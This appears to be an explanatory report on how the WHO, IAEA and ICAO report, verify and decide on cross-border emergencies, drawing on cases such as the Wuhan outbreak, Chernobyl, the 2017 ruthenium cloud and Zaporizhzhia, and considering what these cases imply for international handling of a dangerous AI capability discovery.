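# How International Bodies Decide Quickly in Technical Emergencies, and Which of Their Methods Would Work for a Dangerous AI Discovery

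## How the WHO, the IAEA and ICAO ordinarily decide

The World Health Organization (WHO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) are intergovernmental organisations in the United Nations system that deal with disease, nuclear energy and civil aviation respectively. Each has more than 180 member states, which fund it, elect its governing organs and decide what it may do.

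In all three fields a technical danger can cross borders within hours. An infected passenger can land on another continent before a laboratory has finished its tests, wind can carry a radioactive release over the nearest border in an afternoon, and a design fault in an aircraft type affects every country where airlines fly it. Nearly 200 governments take far longer to agree. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, but postponed deciding how countries would share dangerous pathogens. Their negotiators ended an eighth meeting in September 2026 without settling that question, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

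Governments may face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence. A dangerous capability discovery is a finding, usually by the company that built an AI model or by an outside tester, that the model can do something that could cause serious harm across borders, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. The WHO, the IAEA and ICAO have handled emergencies for decades, and their record is a guide to how states might act on such a finding in time.

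### The World Health Organization

The WHO was founded in 1948. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* puts its membership at 193, excluding the United States, which gave a year's notice of withdrawal in January 2025. In May 2026 the other members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues stayed unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The decision implies that they still considered the United States a member, at least for some purposes.

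Under the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), every member sends delegates to the World Health Assembly, which meets once a year, sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. The Executive Board or a majority of members can call a special session. Each member has one vote. According to the 1947 print of the voting articles at the National Library of New Zealand, treaties, amendments to the Constitution and other "important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and all other questions need a simple majority.

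The World Health Assembly elects 34 states to the WHO's Executive Board for three-year terms, with at least three from each WHO region. Each state names one person with technical qualifications in health, and the Board meets at least twice a year. Article 28 of the WHO's 1946 constitution allows the Board to take measures "to deal with events requiring immediate action", including authorising the Director-General to take the steps needed to fight an epidemic. The Director-General runs the staff under the Board's authority, may not take instructions from any government, and can now also declare an international health emergency.

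A treaty adopted by the World Health Assembly binds only the WHO members that accept it. Each member has 18 months to act on acceptance, and one that does not accept in that time only has to explain why. Regulations on the spread of disease instead bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The main example is the International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to health risks that cross borders. Governments adopted them in 2005, and amendments took effect in September 2025. A state bound by a treaty or set of regulations is called a State Party to it, and members of the same organisation can be parties to different texts. KFF notes, for example, that the United States is not bound by the amended regulations.

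### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and verifies, through inspections and accounting it calls safeguards, that nuclear material does not go into weapons. It was founded in 1957, after an earlier body with similar aims had failed. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, achieved almost nothing in six years of debate, much of it over how much access inspectors should have, and the UN dissolved it in 1952 (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*).

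The IAEA had 181 members in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Under its Statute, they meet every year in a General Conference, where each has one vote. Budget questions, amendments to the Statute and the suspension of a member need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Everything else needs a simple majority, unless members choose to require a larger one.

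Most of the power in the IAEA lies with its Board of Governors, which has 35 members and ordinarily meets five times a year, though it may set its own dates. The outgoing Board designates 13 members from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including at least one from each of eight world regions, and the General Conference elects the other 22. This gives the leading nuclear states a near-permanent place but no veto, because each governor has one vote and a simple majority decides most matters. The quorum is two-thirds of the whole Board, so a meeting cannot decide anything if 12 governors are absent.

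The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the approval of the General Conference. The Director General works under the Board's control.

In 2026 the IAEA's Board made two decisions on Iran, neither of which needed consensus. In June it passed a resolution demanding that Iran give inspectors access to its nuclear sites and account for its near weapons-grade uranium, but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). Later that year it did refer Iran to the Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

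Russia's mission in Vienna said that the IAEA's General Conference ended in September without agreeing on any of its five traditional resolutions, which set priorities for the agency's staff on subjects such as nuclear safety, security and safeguards (РИА Новости, the Russian state news agency, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). The mission added that the session finished about 20 hours sooner than the year before. Russia is an interested party, and its mission did not say who had objected. Egypt's foreign ministry said the conference did adopt its own proposal on safeguards in the region, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

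### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The Chicago Convention of 1944 established ICAO. The 193 states party to it all sit in ICAO's Assembly, which meets once every three years, far less often than the equivalent WHO and IAEA bodies. Each state has one vote, and a majority of the votes cast decides most questions.

The Council governs ICAO between Assemblies. It had 36 member states until 2026 and now has 40. The Assembly fills the seats by secret ballot in three categories: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states that ensure every major region is represented. No country holds a seat by right. *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists the 40 members, and Russia is not among them. An ordinary Council decision needs a majority of all members, now 21 votes. The Council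 elects a President, who has no vote, and appoints the Secretary General, who heads the staff.

The ICAO Council's most useful feature for acting quickly is that it can meet without waiting for ministers to fly in. According to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026), each Council state keeps a permanent delegation in Montréal, and the Council sits through most of the year.

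The same paper shows how slowly the wider membership moves. The Assembly voted in 2016 to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40, but the change needed 128 ratifications and took effect only on 12 June 2026. Earlier enlargements were similarly slow, and the IAEA has been slower still. Its members approved a Board of 43 in 1999, but according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, two-thirds of all members must first accept the change, which is about 121 governments at the present membership.

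| Enlargement | Plenary approved it | Took effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Council, 27 to 30 | March 1971 | January 1973 | 1 year 10 months |
| ICAO Council, 30 to 33 | October 1974 | February 1980 | 5 years 4 months |
| ICAO Council, 33 to 36 | October 1990 | November 2002 | 12 years 1 month |
| ICAO Council, 36 to 40 | 2016 | June 2026 | nearly 10 years |
| IAEA Board, 35 to 43 | 1999 | not in force by September 2026 | 27 years so far |

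In each case the delegates had already voted, but governments took years to ratify the change. No single state could have blocked any of these changes, but several dozen states with no reason to hurry were enough to delay them.

Once the 2016 amendment was in force, ICAO moved quickly to fill four Council seats. The Council proposed suspending the Assembly's usual notice periods so that candidates could come forward by 10 a.m. on 20 November 2026 and states could vote that afternoon. Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the seats that day, Ethiopia and Türkiye with 133 votes each, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026).

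### Consensus and veto points

Consensus means that members adopt a decision without a vote because none of them objects, even if some do not actively support it. Mayhew describes an example from 1956, when 12 states drafted the IAEA Statute. Some said they would raise reservations later, at the full conference, but none blocked the draft, so it went forward.

A veto point is a step at which one actor can stop a decision, or delay it indefinitely, by refusing consent, access or information. The best-known veto, held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, is written into the UN Charter, but many others have no legal text behind them. Where members insist on consensus, any one of them can block a decision, and a government can do the same by keeping inspectors away from a site.

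The three charters allow majority votes on nearly everything, but the bodies prefer consensus. ICAO describes its Assembly as pursuing "diplomatic and technical consensus", without giving a reason. The main reason is probably that a vote settles little when the losing states have to carry out the result. None of the three bodies has police or courts that can make a government close an airport or open a laboratory to inspectors, so an outvoted state can ignore a recommendation, decline to ratify a treaty or stop responding.

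A second reason is that states have equal votes in the plenaries regardless of their money or expertise, so a coalition of small states could outvote the countries that own most of the reactors or pay most of the budget. Conversely, India's delegate warned in the 1956 talks that a Board controlled by a few industrial countries would produce "in the atomic age a colonial situation". Consensus reassures both sides because neither can impose a result on the other.

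Members can also leave. The WHO cut almost 3,000 positions, 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025, and KFF links the cuts to the loss of US funding. The United States did not leave over a lost vote, but the cuts give every other member a reason to avoid outvoting a large contributor.

Deciding by consensus causes delay, and often vagueness. When the Health Assembly took up Argentina's notice of withdrawal in May 2026, it reached a compromise by consensus. It took note of the notice and decided that no further action was desirable "at this stage", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. The text mentions Argentina's departure without recognising it. A diplomat complained to Health Policy Watch that last-minute amendments had caught delegations by surprise and held up the process by hours. Leaving the matter open may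 be a good outcome for a question of legal status, because little happens in the meantime, but a shipment of dangerous cargo would leave before the matter was settled.

Smaller organs can have the same problem. In February 2026 the WHO Executive Board was supposed to offer guidance on the American and Argentine withdrawals, but it avoided the American one. Of its 34 members, only Israel commented on the American withdrawal, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In the Iran case, by contrast, the IAEA Board had a majority willing to vote. The possibility of a vote probably also makes consensus easier to reach, since a delegation that expects to lose has good reason to settle for a change of wording.

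### The five steps of an emergency

Emergencies in health, nuclear energy and aviation differ a great deal, but the response to each tends to involve the same five steps:

1. Reporting. Someone who knows of the danger tells the international body, as when a health ministry informs the WHO of an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases.
2. Checking. Someone finds out whether the report is true and how bad things are, as when IAEA inspectors visit a plant and measure the material there.
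3. Declaring. An official or an organ formally announces an emergency, as the WHO Director-General can do for an outbreak.
4. Instructing. An authority tells others what to do or stop doing, as when a national aviation regulator orders airlines to ground a type of aircraft until mechanics have inspected it.
5. Changing the rules. States alter their standing obligations, as WHO members did when they amended the International Health Regulations.

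Real cases do not always follow this order. A regulator may ground an aircraft before anyone has finished checking, and some emergencies end without any change to the rules.

The full membership is unlikely to take many of these steps within days, because two of the plenaries meet once a year, ICAO's meets once every three years, and a special session takes time to convene. Whether states took each fast decision by consensus, or whether it came from officials, small organs and rules agreed beforehand, matters for AI. Governments could wait for a dangerous capability discovery and then negotiate only if they can reach consensus quickly when they are frightened enough. Otherwise, they would have to decide who may act, and on what evidence, before anyone makes the discovery.

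## Raising the alarm: who must report, to whom and how fast

An international body can act only on dangers it knows about, and the first people to learn of one usually work for a hospital, a power plant or an airline. International rules on health, nuclear energy and aviation all require governments to report such dangers. The rules differ in which events governments must report, how quickly they must do so, and whether anyone else may report if a government does not.

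### Disease outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), each State Party runs a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Article 6 requires the state to assess health events on its territory and to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The state must do this before the Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC. The amended text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

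The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first sick patient. Annex 1 requires every state to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government that uses both periods in full has three days from the moment a report reaches the capital. Local health workers must pass information upwards "immediately", but no deadline covers the time a doctor takes to notice something odd.

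Annex 2 contains the test for whether an event is notifiable. It sorts events into three groups:

- A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The state must always notify.
- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and other diseases of special national or regional concern. The state must always put the event through four questions.
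- Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The state must put it through the same four questions. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

The four questions are:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
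4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify the WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the questions. With fewer than two, it need not notify yet but must reassess when it has more information. Each question has sub-questions, and a "yes" to any of them counts as a "yes" to the question. The threshold can be low. For example, the answer to question 4 is "yes" if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information about the event. If an event falls short of the threshold, or the state knows too little to assess it, Article 8 provides that the state "should" keep the WHO advised, where before the amendments it provided only that the state "may" do so.

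Article 9 lets the WHO consider reports of an outbreak from sources other than the government concerned, though it must consult that government and try to verify the reports before acting. Other governments that find evidence of a health risk abroad, in the form of infected travellers, disease-carrying insects or contaminated goods, must tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

The rules also reward a state for reporting first. The WHO may not make a government's notification generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, such as the WHO declaring a PHEIC or confirming that the disease has spread internationally. Reports from outside sources do not have this protection. On paper, a government that notifies the WHO therefore keeps more control over the news than one whose outbreak the WHO learns about from the press.

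### The Wuhan cluster

The first weeks of COVID-19 show how the Annex 2 test works and how a state can fall short of it. The dates of events in China come from Oxford University Press's *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on a book by the political scientist Dali Yang.

By 27 December 2019 several Wuhan hospitals had reported pneumonia of uncertain cause to local disease control centres. That day a laboratory in Guangzhou identified a new coronavirus in a sample from one of the patients. On 29 December another hospital reported seven cases to the city and provincial health commissions. The first three were members of one family with no known connection to the Huanan Seafood Market, where investigators were looking for the source. Late on 30 December George Gao, the director of China's national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak from social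 media.

An official who filled in Annex 2 that night, with all of this information to hand, might have answered as follows.

| Question | Evidence on 30 December 2019 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Unexplained pneumonia in several hospitals, a family cluster, a city of about 11 million people, no known deaths | Probably yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Unknown cause, and a laboratory finding of a new coronavirus | Yes |
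| Risk of international spread? | No known case abroad, but a city with international flights | Arguable |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS, a similar outbreak, had led to travel warnings in 2003 | Yes |

The answers to questions 2 and 4 would have required a notification even if an official had argued for waiting because there were no deaths and no cases abroad. If the assessment had taken place on 30 December, the notification would have been due on the 31st. At the latest, if the national authorities first heard late on 30 December and took the full 48 hours to assess the reports, it was due by late on 2 January.

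A diagnosis of SARS would have settled whether the outbreak had to be reported, because even one case is always notifiable. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for saying that SARS or a similar virus had caused the outbreak.

The WHO learned of the cluster from public sources rather than through a notification. On 31 December the Wuhan health commission published its first advisory, with national approval, which disclosed 27 cases and did not mention the coronavirus. The WHO's office in China found the advisory on the commission's website the same day and sent a translation to the regional office, according to a chronology that WHO (2020) published the following June. The WHO's system for scanning open sources also picked up a report about the cases on ProMED, an outbreak alert service run by a scientific society. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities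 for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. Officials supplied it on 3 January, and the WHO alerted all its members two days later.

In its first timeline, from April 2020, the WHO wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster but did not say to whom, which caused some confusion. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, carried an AFP story on the correction. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a journal article, says Chinese officials informed the WHO within a week of identifying the first cases, which does not fit the WHO's own later account. The article's comparison with SARS is better supported. The first SARS cases dated from mid-November 2002, and the WHO received its first report on 10 February 2003, about twelve weeks later. In the COVID-19 outbreak, the first officially recorded patient fell ill on 8 December 2019, and the WHO knew of the cluster 23 days later.

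Article 6 also requires a state to keep sending the WHO timely and accurate information, including laboratory results, after its first notification. If these updates are late or inaccurate, the WHO can be misinformed even though the state notified it on time. China handled its updates badly. A team in Shanghai had the complete genome of the virus on 5 January and warned the national health commission, but the WHO did not announce that it had received the genetic sequences until 11 January. On 15 January the commission told the WHO that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low, yet the same day it sent provincial health authorities 63 pages of confidential instructions on controlling the disease, for action within five hours.

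### Nuclear accidents

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April a worker passing a detector set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff looked for a leak at their own plant and found none. Readings elsewhere in Sweden and the direction of the wind then pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced the accident at nine that evening, more than 67 hours after the explosion.

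No general treaty then obliged a state to warn others of a nuclear accident. Governments adopted one within five months, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It applies when three conditions hold:

- The accident involves a type of facility or activity on the convention's list, under the jurisdiction or control of a State Party. The list includes all nuclear reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport of nuclear fuel, and radioactive sources in medicine and industry.
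- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed or may cross a border, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every country that the release may physically affect. It must give the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. It must "promptly" follow with what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The IAEA passes the notification on to its members and to the other parties. The convention sets no deadline in hours. "Forthwith" is stricter than the 24 hours in the IHR because it allows no grace period, but a breach is harder to prove.

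The convention also has no equivalent of Article 9 of the IHR. It does not require a country that detects radiation from an unknown source to tell anyone, and it gives the IAEA no express mandate to act on such a report.

The convention's list does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the list but do not have to. Read literally, the convention covers the reactor of a nuclear submarine but not the warheads on board. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have said they intend to report weapons accidents as well, but this commitment is voluntary. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties. North Korea, which has tested nuclear weapons, is not among them.

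In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. They found almost no other radioactive substances alongside it, which suggested that it came from a plant that handles spent fuel rather than from a reactor accident. The IAEA asked governments whether anything had happened on their territory, and none reported a release. In November France's radiation protection institute concluded that the source most probably lay between the Volga and the Urals. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, denied any accident at its sites. A large international team of scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and named the Mayak reprocessing complex as the likely source. No state has acknowledged the release.

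The case exposes a weakness in the convention's third condition. The levels over most of Europe were far too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state and did not require notification. The state where the accident happened makes that judgment first, and it usually has the most to lose from reporting.

### Aircraft

Aviation has two reporting systems, one for accidents and one for defects. The rules on accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, published as ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). If a foreign aircraft crashes, the country where it happened must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the home country of the airline. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. It must send the notice "with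 a minimum of delay", even if details are missing, and supply those later.

The same duty covers "serious incidents", which are events in which there was a high probability of an accident. According to a note in Annex 13, accidents and serious incidents differ "only in the result". If the country where a serious incident happened does not know about it, the country of registry or of the airline must notify that country and the countries of design and manufacture.

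The system for defects comes from Annex 8. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *SD Airworthiness of Aircraft Part 2 ICAO Requirements* (2025) adapts the annex for a country that has no aircraft industry and relies on foreign authorities for safety information. When Fiji first registers an aircraft of a particular type, it informs the country with jurisdiction over the designer. From then on, that country must send Fiji any information it finds necessary for keeping the type safe, including notice that it has suspended or revoked the type's certificate. *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), a paper Brazil submitted to the ICAO Assembly, explains that this information often takes the form of airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to fix, restrict or ground a type of aircraft. Fiji must adopt the information directly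 or assess it and take appropriate action.

For larger aircraft, the country of registry must also have a system that sends reports of faults and defects in the other direction, to the company responsible for the design. This includes defects that only "might cause" a safety problem. If a mechanic in Fiji found a crack in a wing part, the report should reach the designer, and the designer's national authority would have to decide whether every operator in the world needed to act.

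The Annex 8 system is the closest existing parallel to a dangerous capability discovery, because it also carries news about a property of a product before anything has gone wrong. The rules on disease and nuclear accidents apply once something has happened, even if nobody is yet ill or exposed.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who must tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHR, Article 6 | An event that may constitute a PHEIC | The affected state tells the WHO | 24 hours after assessment |
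| IHR, Article 9 | Evidence of a health risk abroad | Any other State Party tells the WHO | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
| Early Notification Convention | A release that may matter for safety in another state | The responsible state tells the IAEA and the states at risk | "Forthwith" |
| Chicago Convention, Annex 13 | An accident or serious incident | Usually the state where it happened tells the states linked to the aircraft, and ICAO for larger types | "Minimum of delay" |
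| Chicago Convention, Annex 8 | Information needed to keep a type safe | The designer's state tells states that have registered the type | No fixed time |

### Why governments stay silent

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists within days. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) explains that a report can prompt other countries to impose restrictions, but can also bring medical help and vaccines. Fear of economic damage made China slow to disclose SARS, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006). Under the previous regulations, from 1969, states often failed to report notifiable diseases and routinely imposed excessive restrictions on states that did report them.

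International health rules have long asked states to report outbreaks and, in return, asked other states to limit the harm they do to trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) traces this bargain to the first international sanitary conference, held in 1851 in response to cholera. States have found it hard to keep the second half. During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than 30% of governments violated the WHO's travel recommendations, according to research cited in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, and many governments imposed blanket travel bans at the start of COVID-19. A health minister deciding whether to report an outbreak today has good reason to expect similar restrictions.

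Fear of blame also deters people below the national level from reporting. In Wuhan, the failure to report began locally. The city's health commission asked hospitals for information about their cases on 30 December but demanded secrecy. That evening George Gao read news online that had not reached him through his own reporting system. On 9 January a Wuhan hospital entered two cases in the national reporting system, which confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared from it. According to *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a 2026 study of field epidemiologists, local delays set back the global response to COVID-19 by several weeks. Such delays have persisted for nearly 20 years since governments adopted the current regulations.

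Aviation's rules give governments less to fear from reporting an accident. Under Annex 13, investigations are meant only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The notice goes mainly to countries that can help because they know the aircraft or its crew. An airliner crash is also very hard to hide, so a government gains little by saying nothing.

Secrecy is the hardest motive to remove, especially where civil and military work overlap. Mayak, for example, made plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The same overlap could affect AI. A company may consider its model's capabilities a trade secret, and its government may consider a model that is very good at finding security flaws a military asset.

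### What outside detection changes

A government gains little by hiding an emergency that its neighbours have already detected. Sweden's measurements led the Soviet Union to admit the Chernobyl accident publicly within a day. The 2006 article on the new health regulations argued that the WHO's use of non-government sources had similarly reduced the incentive to hide outbreaks, and the WHO's discovery of the Wuhan statement on the day of publication supports this. However, a Chinese authority had chosen to publish that statement. Without it, the WHO would have had to rely on leaks and on ProMED until travellers carried the virus abroad. On 13 January, two weeks after the Wuhan advisory, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China and notified the WHO.

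In the ruthenium case, scientists could measure the cloud and estimate where it came from, but they could not make the responsible state explain what had gone wrong or whether it could happen again. Outsiders can often establish that something has happened, but without the help of the state concerned they rarely learn the details needed for a response, such as the genome of a virus or the condition of a damaged plant. International bodies try to obtain those details through verification, which has its own rules.

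Detection also depends on physical traces that cross borders, such as radioactive particles or infected people. A dangerous AI model leaves no such trace while it stays on the company's servers. Before release, other governments would probably hear of the danger only from the company, an outside tester, a leak or their own intelligence services. After release, researchers in any country can test the model, but people can also misuse it.

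### Duties on states, not companies

All of these duties fall on states. The IHR do not oblige a hospital to report to the WHO, nor does the Early Notification Convention oblige a power company to report to the IAEA. The convention covers accidents at facilities of "persons or legal entities" under a state's jurisdiction or control, so a state must report accidents at private plants as well as its own. Similarly, Annex 8 requires each country to decide what airlines, designers and maintenance firms must report to its aviation authority, and the firms' obligation comes from national law.

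Mandatory reporting works where governments already regulate the industry closely. Reactors, airlines and aircraft designers operate under licence, and a regulator can withdraw the licence of a firm that conceals a defect. It is weaker in health, where a state depends on thousands of doctors and local officials to notice a problem and report it.

None of these treaties requires a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, to report a dangerous capability discovery to an international body. Whether it must tell its own government depends on national law, and only some jurisdictions have begun to pass laws on reporting AI incidents. If states agreed to report such discoveries within 24 hours of assessing them, the 24 hours would start only after a government had found out. A government with no reporting law might find out from social media, as George Gao did.

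## Checking the facts when a state controls access

Most of the evidence needed to check a report is usually in one country, and the WHO, the IAEA and ICAO cannot enter a country against its government's will. Their options depend on what the government agreed to beforehand and on how much it would lose by refusing.

### Disease outbreaks

Article 10 of the IHR covers reports that reach the WHO from someone other than the government concerned. The amended text that WHO sent to governments in 2024 sets out four steps:

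1. The WHO tells the government what it has heard and asks for verification.
2. The government must reply or acknowledge the request within 24 hours, and within the same 24 hours provide the public health information it has. It must also supply what a formal notification would contain, such as case numbers and laboratory results.
3. The WHO must offer to help the government assess the risk of international spread and the adequacy of its control measures. It may offer to send foreign experts to support an assessment on site.
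4. If the government does not accept the offer and the risk is serious enough, the WHO "should" tell other states what it knows, taking the government's views into account.

The regulations define verification as information a state gives the WHO to confirm the status of an event on that state's territory, so the government does the checking.

The fourth step is the only sanction in the article. Before the amendments, the wording was that the WHO "may" share its information. The new wording makes it harder for the WHO to justify staying silent, but it still imposes no firm duty. The WHO can also share only what it has already learned from other sources. The threat of sharing has some force because other governments may respond with travel restrictions.

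China missed the 24-hour limit in January 2020, when it took two days to answer the WHO's first request about the Wuhan cluster. The IHR set no penalty for a late reply.

WHO staff based in the region visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January. A larger mission followed only after the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January. It ran from 16 to 24 February, starting nearly seven weeks after the WHO learned of the cluster. Only some of its 25 Chinese and foreign experts went to Wuhan.

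The mission to study the origin of the virus took much longer. The World Health Assembly asked for this work in May 2020, and the international team landed in Wuhan on 14 January 2021 and spent its first two weeks in quarantine. Chinese scientists had already carried out most of the studies, and the visitors reviewed the results with them. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said that the team had asked for raw data on 174 early patients and received mostly summaries.

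The joint report, published on 30 March 2021, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", although the team had not audited any laboratory. Tedros said the same day that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. In July China rejected a second phase that would have included laboratory audits. Four years later the WHO's advisory group on the virus's origins was still asking for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients.

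The 2021 mission shows a risk of joint assessments. The host chooses what the visitors see, and the visitors' names on the report make its conclusions look more independent than they are.

### Nuclear accidents

A government also rates the severity of its own nuclear accidents, and the IAEA circulates the ratings but cannot overrule them. The ratings use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 so that officials could explain accidents to the public in consistent terms. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. At level 7, the release is equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131.

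A tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident level 4 the next day, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April, 32 days after the accident began. The regulator had rated the reactors separately in March, but in April it treated them as one event and estimated a radioactive release of 370,000 terabecquerels, several times the level 7 threshold. The head of the French regulator had publicly rated the accident level 6 within the first week.

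The late rating probably did little direct harm, because evacuations don't depend on it. Japan ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, when its rating was still 4. But if foreign help or restrictions had depended on the rating, they would have started a month late.

The other treaty adopted after Chernobyl, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers help rather than inspection. A state that needs help "may call for" it from other states or from the IAEA, and must say what kind it wants. Each state asked decides whether it can help and on what terms. The requesting state directs the work on its territory, and both sides must keep confidential information secret. The helpers must make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before they tell the public about their work. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time.

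The convention gives no one the right to investigate an accident that a government denies, but it lets a state ask for help even if the accident began elsewhere. A country downwind could therefore bring in IAEA experts to measure fallout on its own soil without permission from the country where the release occurred.

Between accidents, governments check each other mostly through written reports. Under the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), each state reports on its own civil nuclear plants, and the other parties review these reports at meetings no more than three years apart.

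### The Zaporizhzhia plant

At Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, two governments could obstruct access. Russian forces seized the plant on 4 March 2022, but Ukrainian staff kept running it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, offered to lead a mission, but the experts needed Russia's cooperation to enter the plant and Ukraine's to cross the front line safely.

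Ukraine's nuclear company objected in June that a visit would legitimise the occupation. The two sides also disagreed over whether the experts should travel through Ukrainian or Russian-held territory. The route mattered because it could suggest whose plant it was. Shelling around the site in August increased the pressure for an agreement. The mission arrived through Ukrainian-held territory on 1 September, 181 days after the seizure, and the IAEA has kept experts there since.

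Even then, the occupiers controlled which parts of the plant the experts could see. In early July 2023 Ukraine alleged that Russian forces had placed objects resembling explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The IAEA asked to look, gained access to the roofs on 3 August and found no explosives, but it could not establish whether anything had been there a month earlier.

### Iran since June 2025

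Iran's case differs because Iran has a standing legal duty to admit inspectors under its Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July.

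Inspectors regained some access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records inspections at the Bushehr power plant from late August and an agreement in Cairo on 9 September covering all declared sites. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution on its nuclear programme. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited none of the damaged facilities and all the undamaged ones except one that contained no nuclear material.

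The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Since then inspectors have returned only to Bushehr, in June and September. According to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi said the interim deal between Washington and Tehran required access, while Tehran said key sites would stay closed until a final deal.

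The most urgent question is what has happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA aims to detect within a month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. In June, its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) acknowledged that the agency could give no information on the current size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency also did not know the precise location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant the day before the first attacks, and inspectors had been due to visit it on the day the bombing started.

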